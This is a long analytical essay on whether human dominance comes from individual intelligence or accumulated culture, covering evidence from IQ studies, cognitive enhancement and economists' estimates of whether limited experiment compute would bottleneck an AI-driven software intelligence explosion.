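The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a more radical explanation in *The Secret of Our Success*, which is that individual people aren't all that clever. Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his argument in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*. He argues that people live in so many habitats and dominate so many other animals because of the tools and institutions that cultures have accumulated, not because individuals are innately smart. Clarke and Heyes are sympathetic to this general view.

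Henrich supports this claim with stories of European explorers who starved where local people lived well. One is about Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills, who crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61. In April 1861 they returned to their depot at Cooper Creek with one surviving companion, John King, a few hours after the men waiting there had left. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later found the plant and began making the flour themselves. Wills recorded in his diary that he was eating plenty of it and getting weaker. He and Burke had died by about the beginning of July. King lived with the Yandruwandha until a search party found him in September.

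The likely explanation is that nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Yandruwandha methods of preparing it, which included roasting it and mixing the flour with a lot of water, seem to have made it much safer. Scientists had not yet discovered the vitamin in 1861, so nobody at Cooper Creek could have known about it, but the Yandruwandha didn't need to know because they had inherited a procedure that worked.

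Wills was a trained surveyor, so the story is good evidence that a capable adult can't quickly reinvent what a culture has learned. It was a harsh test, though, since the men were exhausted and had only a few weeks. Trial and error over many generations may have been enough to find the procedure, but chemists later found out why it works, and that knowledge can help people make other foods safe. The chemists had to reason as well as draw on inherited knowledge.

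### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but couldn't read and hadn't been to school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or telling which of two amounts was larger. The other six were about dealing with others, such as following someone's gaze. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

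The children did not have about the same advantage on both kinds of task, as we would expect if people simply have more general intelligence. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Getting a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
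| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for learning from others and that these skills build the rest of human thinking during childhood. Tomasello and Moll (2010) also use the result to argue against the idea that human brains simply have more computing power.

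The result is strong evidence that toddlers are exceptionally good at learning from people. It is weaker evidence against a human advantage in general intelligence, partly because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were two and a half. Since the children already matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks, one could equally well conclude that children learn about the physical world much faster. The tests measured what each participant could do at one age, not how quickly they were improving.

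The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast. Lucky guesses narrow the gap between good and poor performers, and participants could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Human experimenters ran all the tests, although Herrmann and colleagues report that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using a human instead of an ape.

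They also offer another interpretation. The children beat both kinds of ape on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and did worse only when they had to use a tool. Perhaps people are special in their grasp of hidden causes in general, and other people's intentions are just one kind of hidden cause. That would be a more general ability than social learning, and closer to what Yudkowsky means by intelligence.

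### Do larger populations have better tools?

If human abilities depend mostly on culture, the number of people who share a culture should affect what they can do, even when their brains are the same. Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested this in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They chose islands because continental peoples mix with their neighbours in ways that nobody has measured. For ten island groups, they collected descriptions of the tools people used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which scored 16.

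Among the ten island groups, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13, so 250 times as many people had only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. If these two were typical, doubling the population would add about a quarter to the number of kinds. Ten is a small sample, but Mark Collard and colleagues found the same pattern in 40 small farming and herding societies in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Population explained 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts.

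Henrich had worked out a mathematical reason to expect this in 2004. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group has more chances of producing one of those. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how much a typical copy loses, β is how much copies vary and N is the number of learners. Skill holds steady or improves only if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is seven times β, that takes about 600 people, and when α is nine times β it takes about 4,500. A skill that is somewhat harder to copy therefore needs a much larger population. Once a group is well above the minimum, though, each further doubling adds the same fixed amount to the rate of improvement.

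Henrich built the model to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas separated the island from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones had argued that Tasmanian technology slowly declined afterwards. Henrich proposed that the isolated population was too small to keep its most difficult skills.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that this decline took place. The only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up is the bone point, which they made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They probably stopped making bone points about 4,000 years ago, but they still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters after that, all of which are harder to make. Losing a simple tool while keeping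 more difficult ones is not what the model predicts.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. Anthropologists who study small societies mostly find children learning from their parents, and when Vaesen simulated that kind of learning, the link between population and skill disappeared. Two of the eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation supported population size. One was by Kline and Boyd, and the other, on food-producing societies, was by Collard, who also co-wrote the critique. Neither study accounted for larger societies having more specialists, such as full-time blacksmiths, who get better through practice regardless of how many people they can copy.

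Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, defended the theory, citing laboratory experiments and research on cities and languages. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Henrich et al*, dismissed the Tasmanian effect as a red herring. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, had already disputed the model using data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania. Vaesen and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about Tasmania, because one missing bone tool is weak evidence of a general decline. The wider question is still open. According to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023), some researchers suspect that population size matters more in food-producing societies than among hunter-gatherers, which would fit the split in the results.

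Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can choose the size of the group. In an experiment reported in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues put volunteers in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Over repeated rounds, players could look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and improved the designs more often. But as *Complexity and technological evolution* points out, experiments like this show whether a group can maintain a complex technology, not whether it will invent a more complex one.

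Nicolas Fay and colleagues found the opposite pattern with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Participants saw planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation and then made their own. Planes flew further over the generations only when each person learned from a single predecessor, and even then the improvement was no greater than among people who practised alone. Participants with more predecessors saw better planes but didn't make good use of them. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra examples overloaded their working memory. If so, the benefit of a larger group depends on how much each member can take in.

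### Dividing the credit

The cultural evidence makes it hard to attribute the whole gap between chimpanzees and people to better individual brains. Yudkowsky agrees that to the extent that nuclear weapons are due to large populations and writing, they aren't due to larger brains or better algorithms. But he argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. Children and chimpanzees also differ cognitively in how they learn from others. In the Leipzig experiments, children copied a demonstrated solution 86% of the time, compared with 10% for chimpanzees.

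Brains and culture combine to produce the gap between humans and other primates, somewhat as width and height combine to produce a rectangle's area. If either were close to zero, the gap would be too, so it makes more sense to ask which has been growing than what share each contributes. Human brains have stayed essentially the same throughout recorded history, so the growth since then has come from culture. A better brain was critical in the sense that culture could not begin without it, but culture then supplied most of the increase.

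There is also only one comparison of this kind. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but don't dominate them. Leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. Greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead to control among other animals, so the human case may depend on crossing a particular threshold. With one example, nobody can tell whether that threshold was language, accurate copying, a large enough population or all three together, or whether there is another threshold above it. The example isn't a random draw either, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. Its evolution here is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to produce.

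### A machine that starts with the written record

The two explanations have different implications for an AI that has learned from nearly everything people have written. If human success is mostly due to accumulated culture, AI has already gained much of that benefit from its training data and can't gain it again. People also have access to most of this knowledge, so AI would need to add new knowledge to surpass them, and that could take a while. If the decisive change was a better way of thinking, a further improvement of that kind could still help AI make progress on subjects that people handle badly, and AI could apply it to this written knowledge from the start.

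Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human abilities leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Culture let humans pass on much more of what they learned, and their abilities then grew much faster than natural selection alone could have improved them. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable loss to fix, because developers can already put what people have learned into each new model.

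Yudkowsky responds to arguments about one-time gains by suggesting that people may be only just over the threshold. Human communication is slow and loses a lot of information, whereas AI systems could copy a complete skill exactly and make thousands of copies of their best researcher. He admits that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. But he cites the printing press as counterevidence, since it came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought larger gains than either.

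Copying is still harder for machines than this suggests. Running a language model doesn't change it, so what one copy works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it in a form other copies can use or trains the next model on it. A company that became much better at preserving and sharing what its models work out could see a sudden improvement without the models becoming any better at reasoning.

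## Evidence from differences in human ability and attempts to raise it

Comparing people from the same country can help isolate the effect of a better brain, which comparing humans with chimpanzees can't do, because the people have most other things in common. If ability matters as much as Yudkowsky argues, children who score higher on tests should grow up to discover more, even when they end up at similar universities with similar equipment.

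### What the tests measure

An intelligence test is a collection of short problems, such as continuing a series of numbers, defining a word or choosing the missing piece of a pattern. People who do well on one type tend to do well on the others, and the general factor, or g, is psychologists' name for what the results have in common. An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers set the average at 100 and space the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of people the same age, but the score doesn't mean they are 30% more intelligent than an average person.

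Researchers can collect a score decades before a discovery, which avoids the circularity of judging people's intelligence by their success.

### Following precocious children

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. According to *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006), children who had scored in the top 3% on a school test took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at age 12 or 13. Ordinary school tests don't show the differences between such children, because most of them get nearly everything right. The study has followed more than 5,000 people.

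Twenty years later, 30% of those who had scored at least 500 out of 800 on either half of the SAT had a doctorate, counting medical and law degrees, as did 50% of those who had scored at least 700. About 1% of Americans in general have one.

Achievement also differs within the top 1% of scorers. About 13% of the highest-scoring quarter of this group earned a patent, compared with 5% of the lowest-scoring quarter and 1% of American adults. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports similar patterns for doctorates, scientific papers and high incomes. If IQ scores followed an exact bell curve, the average scores of those two quarters would differ by only about 11 points.

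Four decades on, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, counted a total of 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles among 1,650 participants. But even among participants in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability, only 14.5% had a patent by their mid-thirties. The rate was higher, at 26.6%, in a comparison group of graduate students from leading science and engineering departments. These students had not been selected for their childhood scores, but they had chosen careers in which people often apply for patents.

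High scorers may have had other advantages, such as educated parents or the special courses that the study itself offered. A high score may also just get people into better universities. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people whose highest degree was at the same level, from a sample of 1,586 participants. Those with higher maths scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific paper. The degree therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though upbringing could still explain some of it.

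### Does ability stop mattering above some level?

Many people have thought that ability matters only up to a threshold, often an IQ of about 120, and that above it success depends on luck, character and hard work. In 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators wrote in *Science* that there was little evidence that the very highest scorers have more successful scientific careers.

One reason the idea has lasted is range restriction. Suppose ability and achievement have a correlation of r in the whole population, and the spread of ability within some selected group is a fraction u of the general spread. The correlation within the group is then roughly

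ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r is 0.5 and u is 0.4, the correlation within the group is only 0.22. Ability affects each member's results as much as anyone else's, but the members differ so little in ability that other differences account for more of the variation in their results. A test that is too easy lowers the correlation further by giving the able and the exceptionally able the same score.

Selection can also hide the effect of ability. If a graduate school admits people who have either high scores or unusual drive, the admitted students with lower scores will tend to be more driven, so scores will seem to matter less than they do. A test can also select for the wrong thing. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman tested Luis Alvarez and William Shockley for a study of gifted children and rejected both. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Lubinski and Benbow blame the test,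 which was mostly verbal.

Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little consistent support for a threshold above which greater ability no longer predicts greater creativity. Several of the studies that reported such a threshold were small, and its location varied between studies. In four representative American and British cohorts totaling 48,558 people, nearly all departures from a straight-line relationship between ability in youth and later outcomes were too small to matter.

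Income is the best counterexample. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used test scores from Swedish military conscripts and found that average ability stopped rising above a salary of about €60,000 a year. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. The NZ Herald cites an earlier Swedish finding that the median chief executive of a large company is in the top 17% for cognitive ability, or an IQ of about 114. These findings support Patel's point that power depends on more than intelligence, but they are weak evidence about discovery, because a large salary may reflect luck, connections or a willingness to manage people.

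### Equal scores and unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied 4,710 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Within this elite group, each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Scores on the harder problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones.

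Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, as graduates of the top ten departments. This ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine Olympiad contestants (0.2%) won the medal. It also exaggerates the difference in ability, because the medal goes to only a few people every four years and a narrow lead can be enough to win it.

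Agarwal and Gaule also compared contestants from different countries who had the same score. Those from low-income countries later wrote 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. Dividing these losses by the gain per point gives a rough estimate that, on either measure, coming from a poor country made about as much difference as scoring 13 points lower. The standard deviation of the scores was only 11.

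That exchange rate holds only if equal scores mean equal talent. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder to reach the same score, or entered mainly to get into a good university. Agarwal and Gaule acknowledge both possibilities, but point out that rich countries probably have better training. They estimate that the contestants as a group would have produced 10% more papers if contestants from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones.

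Finnish records allow a more direct comparison of ability with family background. In VoxEU's *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, economists link patents and parents' incomes to the tests that Finnish men take on entering military service. They use the visual-pattern test, which they consider the closest to innate ability. Men with the very highest scores were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men with middling scores, and the likelihood rose more steeply towards the top. They estimate that the probability of inventing would rise by 183% if everyone scored in the top tenth, compared with about 30% if everyone had a father in the top tenth for income. The effect of IQ remained when they compared brothers close in age, who share most of their upbringing.

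Family income also seems to matter more for men of higher ability. Growing up in a family near the top instead of one in the poorest fifth would raise a man's chance of inventing, and the increase would be more than three times as large for a man with a top score as for one with an average score. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) used the distance between the parents' childhood homes and the nearest university to separate the effect of parents' education from other family differences. They found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly increased the chance of inventing, and that Finland's comprehensive school reform in the 1970s weakened this effect.

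So resources can make up for a good deal of missing ability, but they help more able people more. Adding people can sometimes make up the difference too. Going by the patent figures, about three people from the bottom quarter of the top 1% would match one from the top quarter. A company that can run thousands of copies of an AI could close a gap of that size by running more copies, unless no copy can solve the problem.

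### What chess players know

High scorers could discover more because they think better or because they have learned more, and patent counts can't separate these explanations. Chess is convenient for trying to separate them because its rating system measures skill objectively, as *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* explains.

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chessboard for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters had learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, or "chunks". *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess* describes a later version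 of the theory in which players also store larger structures, called templates, in long-term memory.

But the amount of practice needed to acquire this knowledge varies enormously. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) surveyed 104 Argentine players and found that players took about 11,000 hours on average to reach master level, though one needed about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, though *The effect of chess on cognition* notes that some studies find chess players do no better, or even worse. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) found that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems correlated at 0.32 with chess skill among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. Range restriction may explain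 part of the drop, and the growing importance of stored knowledge may explain the rest.

Performance in chess depends mostly on knowledge, but ability affects how fast players acquire it. Nemanja Vaci and colleagues (2019) tracked players over their careers and found that the more intelligent ones gained more skill from the same amount of practice. Similarly, in the precocious youth study, children who scored at least 500 on the SAT could learn a full high school course in three weeks at a summer program, and those who scored at least 700 could learn at least twice as much.

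Knowledge doesn't seem to raise general ability much in return. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* reports an experiment in which 233 schoolchildren learned chess, checkers or neither, and the chess group ended up no better at mathematics than the others. Ordinary schooling has a larger effect, which Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated at between one and five IQ points for each additional year. Psychologists disagree about whether this gain reflects general ability or only the skills that the tests use.

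### Choosing among embryos

Vinge listed biological improvement as one of the routes to superhuman intelligence. The version closest to practice is to create several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), read their DNA and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much this could raise a child's intelligence.

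Siblings inherit different combinations of their parents' genes, so their predicted scores vary. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

Choosing the best of two embryos would gain 4.2 points and the best of a hundred 18.8, which is less than double the gain from the best of ten.

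A gain of 11.5 IQ points would be about the same as the gap between the bottom and top quarters of the top 1%. If the average rose from 100 to 111.5 and the spread stayed the same, nearly ten times as many children would have an IQ above 145.

However, a standard deviation of 7.5 assumes that a DNA test can predict half of the variation in IQ. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates, based on the IQ data then available, that common genetic markers can predict at most about a third, which reduces the gain from ten embryos to nine points. The predictors available in 2019 were far weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that selecting embryos with them would gain about 2.5 points, which would raise the number of children with IQs above 145 by only about 70%. Many couples also get fewer than ten usable embryos from a round of IVF, and some of those won't lead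 to a birth.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects within 50 years. Larger gains would require several generations of selection in a laboratory, where scientists would grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them into new embryos and repeat the process. Researchers have produced mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing this safely in people is much harder.

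### Drugs, implants and AI assistants

Stimulants work within hours, but their effects on healthy people are small. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined the results of many trials and found that methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) improved scores on cognitive tests by an average of 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. Amphetamine had no clear effect. The improvements were mostly in memory and attention, which are not enough on their own to give a researcher better ideas.

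Results on harder problems are less encouraging. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations but chose them less well, and performance tended to fall most among those who had done best on the placebo. In another trial, 39 chess players on methylphenidate or modafinil thought longer about their moves, but their overall results did not improve significantly, because they lost more games by running out of time.

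Brain–computer interfaces have so far mainly helped people recover abilities they have lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used implanted electrodes to produce text at 62 words a minute by attempting to say the words. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Even a faster connection may not make a healthy person much smarter. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimate that human thought and action handle only about 10 bits of information a second, though the senses take in vastly more. If they are right, the main limit is inside the brain, and Yudkowsky's imagined chain of ever-better interfaces would require implants that do some of the thinking.

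AI assistants already do some of people's thinking for them, which can improve their performance without improving their own ability. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Those with access to a chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students who never had it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

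Perhaps this doesn't matter, since a researcher can keep the assistant switched on. But Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone, yet on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the stronger partner and hurt when the AI was. Most of those experiments used AI systems that are now obsolete. If the pattern holds, though, assistance will improve human thinking for a while and then turn into a way of slowing down the AI, apart from tasks where people still have something to add. (Assistance to the people who build AI is a special case, because it can improve the next assistant.)

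The biological routes are also very slow. A child from an embryo selected at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Only then could researchers begin to see whether the selection had produced better scientists, and a second generation would take about as long again. AI developers can test a change on a small model within days and put a successful one into a new model within months, and every copy of that model has the improvement. Good's hope that specially bred geniuses might remove a ceiling on machines would matter only if AI progress stalled for decades.

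### Beyond the human range

An IQ scale is of little use for measuring minds outside the population used to set it. On an exact bell curve, about one person in 77 billion would have an IQ of 200, and that is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Without a group of such people for comparison, a score of 200 has no clear meaning, and a score of 1,000 has even less.

Range restriction applies here too. Compared with all possible minds, people are a narrow group with similar brains, memory limits and lifespans. Even if differences in ability explain only a modest share of the differences in human achievement, they could explain most of the difference in achievement between a person and a much more capable machine. But the Finnish curve, which gets steeper up to the highest scores that conscripts obtain, may flatten just above them if even a brilliant inventor has to wait for materials,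 money or test results.

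## Can more thinking replace more computing? Models and estimates of AI research

AI researchers have to wait too, mostly for computers to run their experiments. This is the basis of the compute bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion. Suppose a company had a million expert AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments. For a while they could run more experiments on the same chips by writing faster code or stopping hopeless runs early. After that, the number of experiments they could run would limit progress. Later discoveries also tend to need more experiments than earlier ones, so progress would slow further, however many researchers the company had.

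Thinking and experiments compete for the same chips, but it is simpler to start by assuming a fixed supply for experiments and asking how much extra thinking would add.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of progress in AI software, L is the amount of cognitive labour and K is the amount of experiment compute. All three are multiples of today's level, so today they equal 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is labour's importance at today's mix: 1% more labour speeds up progress by about α%. The last symbol, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution,

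σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, the cheapest way to do the same research uses about 2% more computing per researcher.

When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of

(1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K.

Take α = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2. Ten times the labour gives

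(0.5 × 10^(−0.2) + 0.5)^(−5) ≈ 2.8,

so progress is 2.8 times as fast. A hundred times the labour makes it 6 times as fast, and infinite labour only 32 times. The table gives the results for other values of ρ, again with α = 0.5 and K = 1.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
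| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends heavily on α. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of what a leading AI company spends on research. If companies spend their money efficiently in competitive markets, an input's share of spending equals its weight, so α would be about a third. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 then falls from 32 to 7.6. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, ten times the labour would only about double the speed.

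### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI progress, used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end early. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of just under six times today's speed.

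Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, responds to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of about 2 to 100. He thinks the ceiling for AI research is probably higher than most of these.

One of his reasons is that this use of the formula extrapolates far beyond the data. Economists often fit it where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by thousands or millions. A quick calculation supports him. With equal weights, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is −0.1 and by 37% if ρ is −0.5. Economists could hardly distinguish these cases with ordinary data, yet the ceiling is 256 times as high in the first as in the second. But the extrapolation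 makes the ceiling uncertain, not necessarily high, because the true curve could also flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

Davidson argues more directly that a factory is a poor guide to AI research. A washing machine manufacturer can't make small washing machines to find out how to make large ones. AI researchers can test an idea on a small model, design more informative tests, or stop a test as soon as the early results look bad. They can also work on things that need few large experiments, such as the software tools that help a finished model do its job. Davidson thinks a company needs only one of these routes to work. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

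Economists also tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run value could apply almost at once. This seems optimistic, since the researchers would need experiments to find the best new way of working.

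Better algorithms could also loosen the limit on experiments. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Running the AI researchers may also take less computing. In the formula, doubling both L and K doubles Y, whatever ρ is. The objection assumes that one input stays fixed, but in this case both would grow.

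### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Critics reply that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments grow as the best models grow, and a more efficient algorithm doesn't help if the company uses the saved computing power to train a bigger model.

Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

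Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, doubts that this settles the matter, because "small" experiments have grown. A leading company's small experiment may now use hundreds of top-end chips, far more computing than researchers had a few years earlier. Experiments of that size may be large enough to show which ideas will work in the biggest models. If so, companies don't need many near-frontier runs, but their small experiments must keep getting larger.

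His team at the University of Chicago also looked at which improvements to language models help at every size. They trained a model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of the full GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Together, three methods that don't depend on scale cut the computing needed to reach a given error by a factor of about 3.5. By contrast, Josephson puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, at 10 to 50 times in large models, with little benefit in small ones. He estimates that improvements that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain from better algorithms.

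The team based this classification partly on published work rather than on tests at several sizes. They also measured only pretraining loss, which leaves out reinforcement learning and gains from longer reasoning. More importantly, researchers don't always need a large experiment to discover a method that works best in large models. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their larger translation model on eight chips for three and a half days, and it still beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German.

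Josephson's other main example is multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Researchers first tried it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a problem, so its value wasn't obvious. However, anyone could have used simple arithmetic to calculate how much memory it would save in a large model, and only its effect on output quality needed a test.

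The dispute is still open. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Davidson, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research might improve these methods. But small experiments may reveal less about the largest models as those models grow.

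In 2025, Davidson guessed that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the bottleneck would have little effect until AI had multiplied the labour by about 100,000. He gave a 10–40% chance that better software alone would at some point bring, within a single year, the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### What four companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' choices instead of borrowing a number from manufacturing. They collected data on DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. Their main results use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to only 25.

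The method relies on prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more computing per researcher. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and σ is 1, the company will use ten times as much per researcher, so it will still divide its spending in the same way. If σ is above 1, it will spend a larger share on computing, and if σ is below 1, a smaller share. In symbols, with H for the number of staff, w for their wage and r for the price of a unit of computing,

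ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant.

The slope of this line is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. If the two have equal weights, ten times the labour would speed up progress about 4.6 times, and a hundred times would speed it up about 35 times. There would be no upper limit to the speed-up as labour increased.

For their second estimate, they assumed that research needs experiments on the scale of the company's largest models, so they replaced K with the number of such experiments a company can run. They calculated this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of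 experiments grows with them.

Both estimates reflect the same shift in the companies' research spending over the decade, with a growing share going to computing rather than people. If they were buying raw computing, it was getting cheaper, so they must have been buying much more of it and relying less on people. If they were buying frontier-sized experiments, each one was getting more expensive because the models were growing. They spent a larger share on experiments anyway, which suggests that they had no good replacement for them.

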